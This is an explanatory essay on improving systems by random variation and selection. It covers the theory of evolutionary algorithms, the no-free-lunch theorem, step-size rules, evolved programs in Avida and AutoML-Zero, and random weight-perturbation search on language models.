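# Self-improvement by random variation and selection: why it works in principle and what it costs

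## What the generate-measure-select loop does and what it guarantees

Self-improvement by random variation and selection is a way to improve a system without understanding how it works. Someone, or the system itself, makes randomly changed copies of the system, measures each one, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. Natural selection acts on living things in roughly this way. Computer scientists have long used programs modelled on it, called evolutionary algorithms, to work on industrial and academic problems.

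The method applies to any quantity that a computer can calculate, such as a chess program's win rate, the running time of a piece of code, or a language model's score on an exam. Its weakness is the number of measurements it needs. Even for a toy problem, that number can range from about a thousand to far more than any computer could make, depending on how the quantity responds to small changes.

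The simplest version fits in a few lines:

```
best  = the system as it is now
score = measure(best)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    variant   = random_change(best)
    new_score = measure(variant)
    if new_score >= score:
        best, score = variant, new_score
```

A variant is a copy of the system with different weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), settings or code. The metric is the number the loop uses to compare variants, and an evaluation is one measurement of one variant. Researchers usually measure how much work a search takes by counting evaluations, because these tend to be the most demanding part, as Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018) point out in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*. The hit rate is the probability that a random variant beats its parent by a stated margin. If one variant in 200 gains at least a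 point on some test, the hit rate at that margin is 0.5%, and finding such a variant takes 200 evaluations on average.

One version, which theorists call the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, has one parent and makes one variant per round by randomly flipping bits in the parent string. Other versions make many variants per round.

The loop is ordinary optimisation when applied to something like the shape of a wing. It counts as self-improvement when the system varies itself, as when a program copies its own weights or source code, alters the copy, and replaces itself with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Self-improvement is recursive only if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. The plain loop does not meet this requirement, because a random number generator proposes the changes, and its proposals are no better informed in round ten thousand than in round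 one, however much the system has improved. The loop becomes recursive only if the changes also improve the process that produces improvements, such as the code that proposes variants.

### Two guarantees

With exact measurement, the best score so far never falls. The proof is the `if` line: the loop replaces the parent only with a variant that scores the same or higher. (Noisy measurement breaks this, since a lucky reading can put a worse variant in the parent's place.)

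The loop is also guaranteed to find the best possible variant eventually, provided every round has a nonzero chance of producing it. A best variant exists because a computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many variants. Suppose the chance is the same in every round, and call it p. The chance of missing the best variant k times in a row is then (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The search always takes one round and then, with probability 1 − p, is back where it began, so the average wait T satisfies T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p rounds. If p varies with the current parent, using its smallest value in this formula gives an upper limit on the average wait.

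A variant with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw takes a million draws to find on average, but 37% of searches will still not have found it after a million draws, and 5% will not have found it after three million.

Neither proof uses any fact about how the system works or why a change helps, so both hold for any computable metric. But neither puts a useful limit on the time, and the general limit is very large. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, describes it for strings of n bits when each round flips each bit with probability 1/n. Whatever the current string, a round has at least a 1/n^n chance of flipping all the wrong bits and no others. The loop therefore finds a best string for any metric on n bits within n^n rounds on average. For 100 bits, this limit is 10^200 rounds, whereas trying every string takes about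 10^30.

The condition on p also matters. A loop that flips exactly one bit per round can get permanently stuck at a string whose one-bit neighbours all score worse. It then has no chance of producing the best string, so the second guarantee no longer holds.

### Matching a hidden string of 100 bits

Suppose the task is to match a hidden string of 100 zeros and ones. Blind guessing draws each candidate independently, so each guess has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being right, and the average search takes about 1.3 × 10^30 guesses. At a billion guesses a second, that is 40 trillion years, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Remembering failed guesses only halves the average number needed, according to a formula that Igel and Toussaint give in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for searches that never repeat a guess.

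Cumulative selection makes each new variant by changing the best one so far, so gains add up. In an example where the metric is the number of correct bits, the loop starts from a random 100-bit string with about 50 correct bits. It flips each bit with probability 1/100 and keeps the result if it has at least as many correct bits as before.

With s bits still wrong, the chance that a round flips one of them and nothing else is s × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), or roughly s/(en), where e is 2.718. The proof in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses the same event. The next gain therefore takes at most about en/s rounds on average. Summing these waits over s from 1 to n gives en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like e × n × ln n. For 100 bits, e × n × ln n is about 1,250.

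*Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) also works out the smaller terms, which bring the average down to about 1,070 evaluations. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr observe that in 37% of rounds no bit flips, and a program that skips the measurement in those rounds needs only about 680 evaluations.

Progress slows sharply towards the end. The share of rounds that fix a single wrong bit and change no other bits falls from about 18% when 50 bits are wrong to about 0.37% when only one is wrong.

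The loop's advantage over blind guessing depends entirely on partial credit. If the metric scores the complete string 1 and everything else 0, all wrong strings tie. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) treats this case under its usual name, the needle in a haystack. The loop then keeps every variant it draws, so *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) treats the search as an undirected random walk. Finding the string takes an average of 2^n/(1 − 1/e) rounds, a result Doerr quotes from earlier work, or 2.0 × 10^30 rounds for 100 bits. This is slower than blind guessing because rounds that flip nothing test the same string again. With an average of c flips per round, the formula in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) is 2^n/(1 − e^(−c)), so flipping more bits brings the average closer to 2^n but never below it.

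Other metrics fall between these two cases or beyond them. If the score rises with each correct bit until three wrong bits are left, then dips, the loop can finish only by flipping all three at once. That step takes about e × n^3 rounds, or 2.7 million. A trap metric rewards wrong bits but gives the top score to the correct string. The loop then climbs to the target's exact opposite, where only flipping all 100 bits at once will help, and the number of rounds needed reaches the n^n limit.

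| Metric on 100 bits | Rounds for the loop | Blind guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for each correct bit | about 1,070 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| The same, with a three-bit dip before the end | about 2.7 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Credit only for the complete string | 2.0 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Trap: credit for wrong bits, top score for the correct string | about 10^200 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The right-hand column never changes because blind guessing makes no use of partial scores, good or bad.

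### The no-free-lunch theorem

Averaged over every possible metric, the loop does no better than blind guessing without repeats. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods perform equally well on average when all possible ways of assigning scores to variants are weighted equally. They assumed finite sets of variants and scores, and they counted only distinct evaluations, so retesting a variant did not count against a method.

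A small case shows why the result holds. There are four two-bit strings, so if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible metrics. Suppose we test 00 and it scores 1. Eight of the 16 metrics fit that result, and 01 scores 1 in four of them and 0 in the other four. The same is true of 10 and 11. We have learned nothing about the untested strings from the first test, so no rule for choosing the next one can be better than any other. Averaged over all 16 metrics, a method that moves toward lower scores finds high scores as well as one that moves toward higher scores.

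Most of the metrics in that average don't resemble real problems. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that weighting every function equally puts the vast majority of the weight on nearly random ones. In a random metric, a variant's score is unrelated to its parent's, whether the two differ in one bit or fifty.

Igel and Toussaint show that, for a set of equally likely metrics, the theorem holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any reshuffling of scores among the variants produces another metric in the set. The needle metrics, one for each possible target, meet this condition because a shuffle just moves the single 1 to another string. On these metrics, no method can find the target in fewer than half of 2^100 evaluations on average. The metrics that count correct bits do not meet the condition. Shuffling one of them can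 give very different scores to strings that differ by a single bit, and the result then no longer counts matches with any target. The loop can therefore outperform other methods on the bit-counting metrics.

Real problems mostly resemble the counting case. Igel and Toussaint show that closure fails if there is a real limit on how steeply the score can change between neighbouring variants, or on how many local optima (variants better than all their neighbours) a metric can have. Few people who tune real systems would doubt that at least one of these limits applies.

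Wolpert and Macready warn that structure in a problem is a reason to prefer a particular method only if the method fits that structure. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) also rejects the common reading of the theorem as a claim that all problems are equally likely. He writes that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, and that performance depends on how well a method is aligned with the problems it meets. The loop assumes that small changes to a good variant often give another good variant, and now and then a better one. The counting metric fits that assumption, and the trap violates it about as badly as possible. For any other system, the way to find out how well the assumption holds is to measure the hit rate.

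### Wolfram's minimal model

Stephen Wolfram's 2024 Wolfram Institute essay *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* applies the loop to cellular automata, which are far less tidy than a bit string. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With three colours, a rule has 26 entries that can vary. Each entry can be any of the three colours, so there are about 2.5 trillion possible rules, and each rule has 52 possible single changes.

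A pattern grows from one coloured cell, and its score is its lifetime, the number of steps before it dies out. Patterns that never die count as failures. The search begins with a rule under which everything dies at once. Each round changes one entry in the rule at random and keeps the change if the lifetime is finite and no shorter than before. Wolfram's examples reach lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps through intricate patterns that nobody designed. In 100 separate runs, the lifetimes kept rising, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

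Changes that don't affect the score are essential. One of the evolved rules uses only 18 of its 26 entries, so the other eight can take any colour, and 6,561 different rules grow the same pattern. Changes to unused entries can accumulate without altering the pattern until one more change brings those entries into use. When Wolfram required every round to improve the score, the search from the same starting rule made one step and stopped. This is why the loop uses a "greater than or equal" sign. The sign also matters for the needle metric, where a loop that accepted only strict improvements would stay at its starting string and, with 50 bits wrong, would need about 10^100 rounds to reach the target.

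The search in this model can also get stuck. When Wolfram changed the goal to a lifetime of exactly 50, most runs stuck at values close to 50, although rules with that exact lifetime exist. With four colours, which allow about 10^38 possible rules, most runs succeeded. In one family of two-colour rules, an exhaustive search of about two billion rules found lifetimes of up to 308, but a search that made one change at a time from the usual starting rule never got beyond a lifetime of 1. The second guarantee does not cover this second search, because it cannot reach the longer-lived rules through single changes.

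The metric must be computable, and lifetime meets this requirement only if each run has a cutoff, because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever die. Wolfram found one rule whose pattern dies after 10,863 steps, so a cutoff of 10,000 would have rejected it as immortal.

Wolfram explains the successes by arguing that a rule with many entries offers many possible changes to try, and that the scores around any rule are irregular enough for at least one change to raise the score. The runs are consistent with this, but he presents part of it as a suspicion and concedes that the tools to determine which goals such a search can reach do not yet exist. For one rule he examines in detail, only one of the 52 possible changes made the pattern last longer, or about 2%. That success rate is workable when each test takes a fraction of a second, as in these experiments,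 but the rate can be much lower in large systems.

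## Generating variants: how often a random change helps

How often a random change helps depends mainly on the size of the change, the number of parameters that have to be right, and how the system is represented, for instance as a list of weights or as the text of a program. For systems made of numbers, theorists have worked out how the first two factors affect the rate on a simple test problem. There is no comparable formula for programs, and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

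### Progress on a smooth bowl

The test problem has n parameters and a single best setting. The metric is the distance from that setting, so lower is better. With two parameters, a graph of the squared distance is a round bowl. The loop changes all n parameters at once by adding a separate random number to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the parent is at distance R from the bottom of the bowl. Any change has one part that points along the line to the bottom and another that points sideways. The part along the line has length σz, where z is a random number from the standard bell curve, negative half the time. The sideways part combines the other n − 1 directions, and when n is large its squared length is always close to nσ². By Pythagoras, the new squared distance is (R − σz)² + nσ². For small steps, this brings the variant closer to the bottom by about

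σz − nσ²/(2R)

The second term is the cost of moving sideways, and it grows with the number of parameters.

To compare problems of different sizes, let s = nσ/R. The gain is then (R/n) × (sz − s²/2), so a variant beats its parent whenever z exceeds s/2. The loop discards failures, so they count as zero, and the average gain per evaluation is

(R/n) × [s × φ(s/2) − (s²/2) × (1 − Φ(s/2))]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. *Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule* (Agapie, 2022) gives the same formula in a review of the theory. The expression in square brackets is largest at s = 1.224, where it equals 0.2025 and 27% of variants beat their parents. *The Quantum Sphere* (Shir, 2026) lists the same constants.

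At the best step size, each evaluation reduces the remaining distance by about 0.2/n of its length on average. Halving the distance takes (ln 2 / 0.2025) × n evaluations, or about 3.4n. With 10 parameters this is roughly 34 evaluations (the formula is an approximation for large n), with a thousand it is 3,400, and with a billion it is 3.4 billion.

Blind guessing does far worse. Agapie quotes a result that, with n parameters, the best of t random guesses inside a ball around the optimum has a distance from the optimum that shrinks like t^(−1/n). Halving that distance takes 2^n times as many guesses, about a thousand times as many for 10 parameters and 10^30 times as many for 100.

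The bowl also shows why a hit rate means little without stating how large a gain counts as a hit. If the changes are small enough, nearly half of them help, whether the system has ten parameters or a billion, but each one gains almost nothing. To close 1% of the remaining distance in a single step, a change must point within 82° of the direction to the bottom, even if its length is ideal. About 8% of random directions do so in 100 dimensions, about 4 in a million in 1,000 dimensions, and fewer than 1 in 10^45 in 10,000 dimensions. Almost every random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the useful one, so a random search there has to rely on very small gains.

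### The size of the change and the one-fifth rule

On a straight slope, half of all random changes help, however big they are. Arnold (2007) gives the average gain per evaluation as σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so larger steps are always better. The curvature of the bowl puts an end to this, because the sideways cost grows with the square of σ. The formulas above give these values for large n:

| Step size | Variants that beat their parent | Evaluations to halve the distance |
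|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the best | 48% | 15n |
| Half the best | 38% | 4.3n |
| Best | 27% | 3.4n |
| Twice the best | 11% | 5.3n |
| Four times the best | 0.7% | 60n |
| Eight times the best | 1 in 2 million | 760,000n |

Steps that are too small waste time roughly in proportion to the error. Steps that are too large can stop the search almost completely.

A fixed step size that works at the start will eventually be too large, because the best step size shrinks as the search approaches the minimum. Agapie works out an extreme case in which the loop draws each variant uniformly from a ball around the parent. If the ball's radius is at least twice the remaining distance R, the chance of success is (R/radius)^n, where n is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and a radius of 2R, the chance is one in 2^100.

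The loop cannot calculate the best step because the distance to the optimum is unknown, but it can count successes. On the bowl, the success rate depends only on s, so a rate well above 27% means the steps are too short and a rate well below it means they are too long. The engineer Ingo Rechenberg turned this into the one-fifth success rule in 1965. In the version that Agapie describes, the loop checks every n rounds what share of recent variants beat their parents. It doubles the step size if the share is above one fifth and halves it if the share is below.

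Rechenberg chose one fifth because he had studied a second test problem, a straight corridor, as well as the bowl. The best success rate in the corridor is 1/(2e), or about 18%, and *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) describes one fifth as a trade-off between the two problems. At a success rate of one fifth, progress on the bowl is 0.188/n per evaluation, only 7% below the maximum. According to *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013), Schumer and Steiglitz had the same idea independently, and so did Devroye.

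The method came out of physical experiments. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) recounts how students at the Technical University of Berlin used it in June 1964 to adjust a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. Changing all the variables at random worked better than changing one variable at a time or using a simple gradient method. Schwefel and a colleague later used the approach to design a nozzle for hot water that turns to steam as it flows through. They also let the number of nozzle segments vary, which produced a strange shape that was better than any known before, though engineers took some time to understand why it worked.

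Rechenberg found in his 1971 dissertation that speed is inversely proportional to the number of variables, though his analysis was approximate. Rigorous proofs came more than thirty years later. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) credits Jägersküpper with proving that progress per evaluation is of order 1/n on the bowl and on stretched versions of it.

The one-fifth rule can fail because it treats every run of failures as a sign that the steps are too long. If the parent sits on a local optimum and only a long jump would help, the rule shortens the steps and makes the jump even less likely. Schwefel found a related problem in 1965 when he tested the loop on a ridge with variables that could take only separate, evenly spaced values. Beyer and Schwefel report that the search could get stuck where all the nearest settings were worse and the changes that would have helped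 were too large to be likely. Schwefel responded by switching to continuous variables and bell-curve changes, which allow a step of any size.

### Only the directions that affect the score count

The figure of 3.4 billion evaluations assumes that all billion parameters matter equally. Shir studies a real optimisation problem where this isn't true. A device called a pulse shaper sets the phase of a laser pulse at N points across its spectrum, and the aim is to produce as much light as possible at double the original frequency. Shifting all the phases by the same amount doesn't change the output, and neither does adding a steady ramp across the spectrum, so only N − 2 independent directions affect the score.

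Shir proves that the loop with a success rule for its step size closes in on the optimum at a steady rate if it starts close enough. Near the optimum, the speed depends on the number of active directions rather than the number of parameters. With 160 settings, it makes little difference whether 158 or 160 directions are active. But if a system had a billion parameters and its score depended equally on only 1,000 independent directions, halving the distance to the optimum would take about 3,400 evaluations. Random changes in the other directions would not affect the score.

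The search is slower when the bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others, because the steep directions limit the step size and progress along the shallow ones is then slow. The rate that Shir guarantees therefore depends on how stretched the bowl is as well as on the number of active directions.

The 1/n law is a theorem, so faster computers and better models do not change it. The effective value of n for any particular system is still an open question. In large trained networks, random changes help much more often than they would if n were the raw parameter count.

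### One changed symbol in a program

A small change to a weight usually makes a small difference to a network's output. Program text has no equivalent of a small change. Take the line `if new_score >= score:` from the basic loop and read it as Python. There are 94 other printable characters, including the space, that could replace the `>`. Ninety of them produce a syntax error. The other four give a line that runs, and all four make the loop worse:

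- `<` keeps variants that score the same or lower.
- `=` keeps only ties.
- `!` keeps any variant with a different score, higher or lower.
- `:` keeps every variant, as long as the current score is not zero.

A success rule for step size is no help here, because a single character is already the smallest possible change.

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the literature after decades of research on evolving programs and found no non-trivial program that had evolved from scratch, without an existing version to start from and without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. An earlier review that he quotes found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

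Yampolskiy gives the example of AI Programmer, a system by Becker and Gottschlich, and remarks that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a reasonable title for the work. The system took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and the program also contained stray characters and unmatched brackets. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. The second text is 8.5 times as long and took more than a thousand times as many generations.

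That is a little unfair, because selection clearly helped. Even with only 26 letters and a space to choose from, blindly guessing a 17-character text would take about 10^24 attempts. But the example supports his main point, since a programmer could write either program in under a minute. He admits the paper was an unreviewed preprint and that he chose it partly because it was extreme.

Yampolskiy considers six explanations for the lack of evolved software:

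- The researchers made programming mistakes.
- Their algorithms do not represent evolution faithfully.
- The simulated environments are too simple.
- The computers are too slow.
- Software is unsuited to evolution, because no path of small improvements leads to a working program.
- Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete.

He mostly discusses computing power, and argues that biological evolution used far more computation than is available to us. But he concludes that the space of working programs is very large and discrete. This fits poorly with his earlier reluctance to accept that software is unsuited to evolution. He had objected that organisms solve environmental problems much as programs solve computing problems, so if evolution could not reach working programs, the standard account of the origin of species would also fail.

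The objection is weak, because organisms and source code may differ greatly in how much random change they tolerate. The review that Yampolskiy quotes describes computer code as less robust than genetic code. Wolfram's cellular automata also tolerate many changes, since some entries in a rule can take any value without affecting the pattern. How often a random change breaks a system depends on the notation chosen to describe it, and programming languages were designed for people who write code deliberately.

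Yampolskiy's conditions also exclude the case that matters most for self-improvement, in which a system starts with a working version of itself. His test requires starting from scratch, though he notes that researchers do use evolutionary methods to improve existing software.

### Avida and the value of partial success

*The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) describes Avida, a platform for digital evolution in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Each program is a circular sequence of instructions from a set of 26. When a program copies itself, it sometimes writes a random instruction in place of the correct one, and these errors are the mutations.

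The language tolerates random changes much better than Python does. Most instructions have a default behaviour when no modifier follows, so almost any sequence of instructions does something. A mutation can still be fatal if it breaks the program's copying code.

Programs can earn extra processor time by reading two 32-bit numbers and outputting the result of any of nine logic operations on them. The simplest include NOT, which flips every bit of a number. The hardest is EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever the two numbers have the same bit and a 0 everywhere else. The only logic instruction in the language is NAND, and building EQU takes five of them, each with the right inputs.

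*The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski et al., 2003) tested whether EQU could evolve. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations where all nine operations earned rewards, with larger rewards for harder operations. It evolved in none of another 50 populations where only EQU earned a reward.

The language and the kinds of mutation were the same in both sets of runs, so the difference came from the metric. Rewarding the simpler operations gave the search partial credit, like the metric that counts correct bits in a hidden string. Rewarding only EQU made the problem close to a needle in a haystack. EQU could still evolve without intermediate rewards, since none out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% per population, but it would have to be much rarer than the 23 in 50 seen with them.

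The experiment partly answers Yampolskiy by showing that random variation can build a function out of several interacting parts, starting from programs that can only copy themselves. But EQU would not pass his one-hour test, and the researchers had to know in advance which simpler operations to reward. For an unsolved problem, the intermediate steps may be hard to identify.

Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, tested how much the language itself matters by making many modifications to Avida's instruction set. They ran 200 populations of 3,600 programs for each version in each of seven environments. Two modifications helped substantially in most environments. One let programs specify more precisely which stored numbers an instruction should use, and the other split the combined input and output instruction in two.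 Some changes were harmful, and most had no consistent effect. Experiments can therefore improve the representation, but most adjustments make little difference in a language already designed for evolution.

### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google set out to evolve complete machine learning algorithms from basic mathematics. Each candidate was a program with three parts, one to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. All three parts began empty. The search could use only mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, so it had no ready-made neural network layers or derivatives.

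The search kept a population of programs. In each cycle it picked a few at random, copied the best of them, mutated the copy and removed the oldest program in the population. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, change one of an instruction's arguments, or replace every instruction in one of the three parts.

The researchers first generated programs at random to find out how rare good ones were. The programs had the easy task of fitting data generated by a linear formula, and the researchers counted a program as good if it did better than a standard hand-written method. Only about 1 program in 10 million was good, even though the researchers had made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the length of each part. For other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as 1 in 10^12.

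On the linear task, evolution was only 5 times as efficient as blind guessing. Each evolutionary run tested 10,000 programs, so this rate implies that about one run in 200 succeeded. The researchers counted at most one success per run, which somewhat understated evolution's efficiency. Even so, a factor of 5 is much smaller than the loop's advantage on the hidden string, where every correct bit earns partial credit. A short program, by contrast, may be one instruction away from a good algorithm and score no better than a useless one.

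Evolution's advantage grew as the tasks became harder. When the data came from a small neural network, blind guessing found nothing. Evolution found a two-layer neural network and the code to train it by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients in neural networks. It did so only when each candidate had to perform well on many different tasks. With a single task, the search copied the correct weights into the program as constants.

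The main experiments lifted the restrictions on program length and offered up to 58 operations. Programs had to tell apart pairs of object types in tiny images. The experiments ran for five days on 10,000 processes, at 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so one experiment could test roughly 10^13 programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs not used in the search. The best algorithm reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images from the same collection, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simple linear method.

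The winning program used several techniques that human researchers had also discovered, including adding noise to the input and averaging weights over the course of training. Real and colleagues attribute the success to stepping stones, meaning intermediate discoveries that improve the score and that later mutations can build on.

AutoML-Zero weakens Yampolskiy's conclusion of two years earlier, since an experienced programmer limited to basic vector operations might well need an hour to write a learning algorithm that beats a two-layer network. But people helped the search a good deal. They chose the three-part structure and the operations, designed tasks small enough for a processor core to run thousands of times a second, and adjusted the finished programs before the final evaluation. The search space also excluded some important techniques, such as convolution, which is standard in image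 recognition. eeNews Europe's *Evolving machine learning algorithms from scratch* quotes the researchers as saying, "We have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

### Which of these limits still stand

Yampolskiy's observation that computers do not write non-trivial software is out of date. Language models now write such programs by proposing informed changes rather than random ones. The obstacle he identified still applies to random edits to ordinary source code, because the rules of programming languages are as strict as they were in 2018.

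The rarity of good programs is a less strict limit, because faster computers can offset it. If 1 program in 10^12 is acceptable, a computer ten times as fast finds one in a tenth of the time. AutoML-Zero could search on this scale because its tests were short. At one second per test, 10^12 tests would take a single processor about 30,000 years.

More computing power helps much less when the metric gives no partial credit. Finding a hidden string of 100 bits takes about 10^30 random tests, so a computer a million times as fast would still need as long as the original computer takes to run about 10^24. The search needs either a metric that rewards intermediate progress, like the one Lenski and colleagues used for the logic function EQU, or a starting point closer to the goal.

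Real and colleagues also tried the second option. They filled the starting population with the working neural network that evolution had produced earlier, then changed the conditions. When the network was limited to 10 passes through the training data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls during training, a well-known way to speed up learning. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 runs did. When training examples were scarce, 8 of 30 runs evolved a step that adds noise inside the network, which helps prevent it from memorising the data. With ten times as many examples, none of the 30 runs did.

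## Starting from a trained model, where random changes help more often

Random changes to the weights of a large, well-trained language model often do no harm, and quite often they help. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that such changes help often enough for plain guessing to compete with standard training methods on several tests. This is the strongest evidence against the view that random search is impractical. Later work has reproduced the gains but has also shown that much of the improvement comes from combining many variants by vote, and that similar gains are possible without changing the weights.

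### Solution density

Gan and Isola call their hit rate the solution density. Let θ be the list of a model's weights and s(θ) its score on some test. They add bell-curve noise ε with standard deviation σ to all the weights. The solution density at margin m is the probability that the score rises by at least m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

The researchers measured this density with σ = 0.005 on Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. On GSM8K, the share of 500 random variants that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest, and on Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. The density also rose with model size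 when variants had to beat the original by several points.

On the smooth bowl, the sideways part of a change with a fixed σ does more harm as the number of parameters grows, so the largest model's score should have dropped most. The measurements show the opposite, which suggests that only a small part of the noise in a large model affects the score.

A plain slope would give a hit rate near 50%. Anything above that must come from ties, which count as hits when m is zero, or from the original model being in a dip. Gan and Isola favour the dip, describing the small models as being on local peaks of accuracy and the large ones as being in a valley with higher ground all around.

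Some of the difference in results between model sizes probably comes from step length, because every model received the same σ. The 0.5B model did improve in later experiments with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, though a vote contributed to that improvement.

### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a method called RandOpt:

1. Draw N random seeds and assign each a noise size of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. A seed is a number from which a computer can regenerate the same noise, so nobody has to store N copies of the model.
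2. Build each variant in turn and score it on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the K seeds with the best scores.
4. Put each new question to all K variants and return the most common answer.

With the usual settings of N = 5,000 and K = 50, a search takes a million answers. Every variant comes from the same parent, so RandOpt runs the generate-measure-select loop only once. The variants are random guesses close to a good starting point, and no later round builds on the ones selected.

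Since no variant depends on another, the search can run in parallel. RandOpt with N = 2,000 took 3.2 minutes on 200 Nvidia GH200 chips, or about 11 chip-hours, to raise the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 70% on Countdown. That is a gain of only about five points. With N = 5,000, the model reached 85.0%.

The main comparison gave each method roughly the same amount of training computation. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that use gradients to make well-scored answers more likely. An evolution strategy also works with random noise, but combines the noise into one step. These are the results for the OLMo model, in per cent, with competition maths (MATH-500) and the classification of chemical reactions (USPTO) as further tests:

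| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 82.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 |
| PPO | 69.0 | 88.4 | 63.1 | 40.2 |
| GRPO | 68.5 | 87.0 | 63.5 | 51.0 |
| Evolution strategy | 71.0 | 87.2 | 69.9 | 45.2 |
| RandOpt, K = 50 | 85.0 | 89.5 | 73.7 | 43.0 |

The methods' compute budgets match only roughly. Gan and Isola count 2 FLOP per parameter and token for RandOpt, which only runs the model forwards, 8 for GRPO and 14 for PPO. By these figures and their published settings, PPO used about half as much compute as RandOpt. GRPO used between 0.8 and 6.5 times as much as RandOpt, depending on whether its batch size counts answers or questions.

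The comparison is also uneven at inference, because RandOpt generates 50 answers to every question and the other methods in the table generate one. When Gan and Isola also applied a vote over 50 answers to the models trained by PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy, all three reached about 79% on Countdown. On GSM8K, the evolution strategy with a vote beat RandOpt for all six models they tested.

The researchers avoided most of the extra computation by training one model on the variants' answers. The 50 selected variants of a 1.5B model wrote 25,000 answers to training questions, and the original model was then trained on the harder examples. It scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the vote among all 50 variants and 58.8% before this training. This added about 2% to the computation used in the search, but the training step used gradients.

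### Where the gains come from

A basic loop keeps one variant, so its gain is what RandOpt achieves with K = 1. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compared this case with a 50-way vote across 25 combinations of model and task. The original models averaged 41.9%, the best single variants 43.5% and the 50-way votes 56.3%. Choosing the best of 5,000 variants therefore raised the average by 1.6 points, and voting accounted for nearly all of the remaining 12.8.

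That 1.6 may be too low. Zhang and colleagues report that the best single variant of the 1.5B model scored 59.1% on GSM8K, but Gan and Isola reported 67.9%, according to *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026). Cendra and colleagues also ran RandOpt with N = 1,000. Their best single variants of the same model averaged 66.1% on GSM8K, up from the original's 61.5%, but 39.8% on MATH-500, slightly below the original's 41.0%. In these runs, the best single variants improved by a few points at most, and not on every task.

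In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested whether the noise has to be in the weights. They ran Gan and Isola's released code on the OLMo model and reproduced the gains, including one of 25 points on Countdown. They then froze the model and changed only its output. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary before choosing the next one, and each variant added its own fixed set of random numbers to those scores. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt. With N = 5,000 for both methods, the results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changing the output was better in three of the others and worse in three.

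An even simpler method did as well on the strong model. Dufour and colleagues drew 50 ordinary samples from the unchanged OLMo model and took the most common answer, which scored 92.1% on Countdown, against 91.7% for weight noise with N = 5,000. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for the same kind of vote, so their comparison seems to have badly understated how well the method that needs the least compute performs.

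Selection still matters when the model is weak and most of its samples are wrong. On Countdown with the 1.5B model, the plain vote reached 24.9%, weight noise 33.2% and output noise 40.4%.

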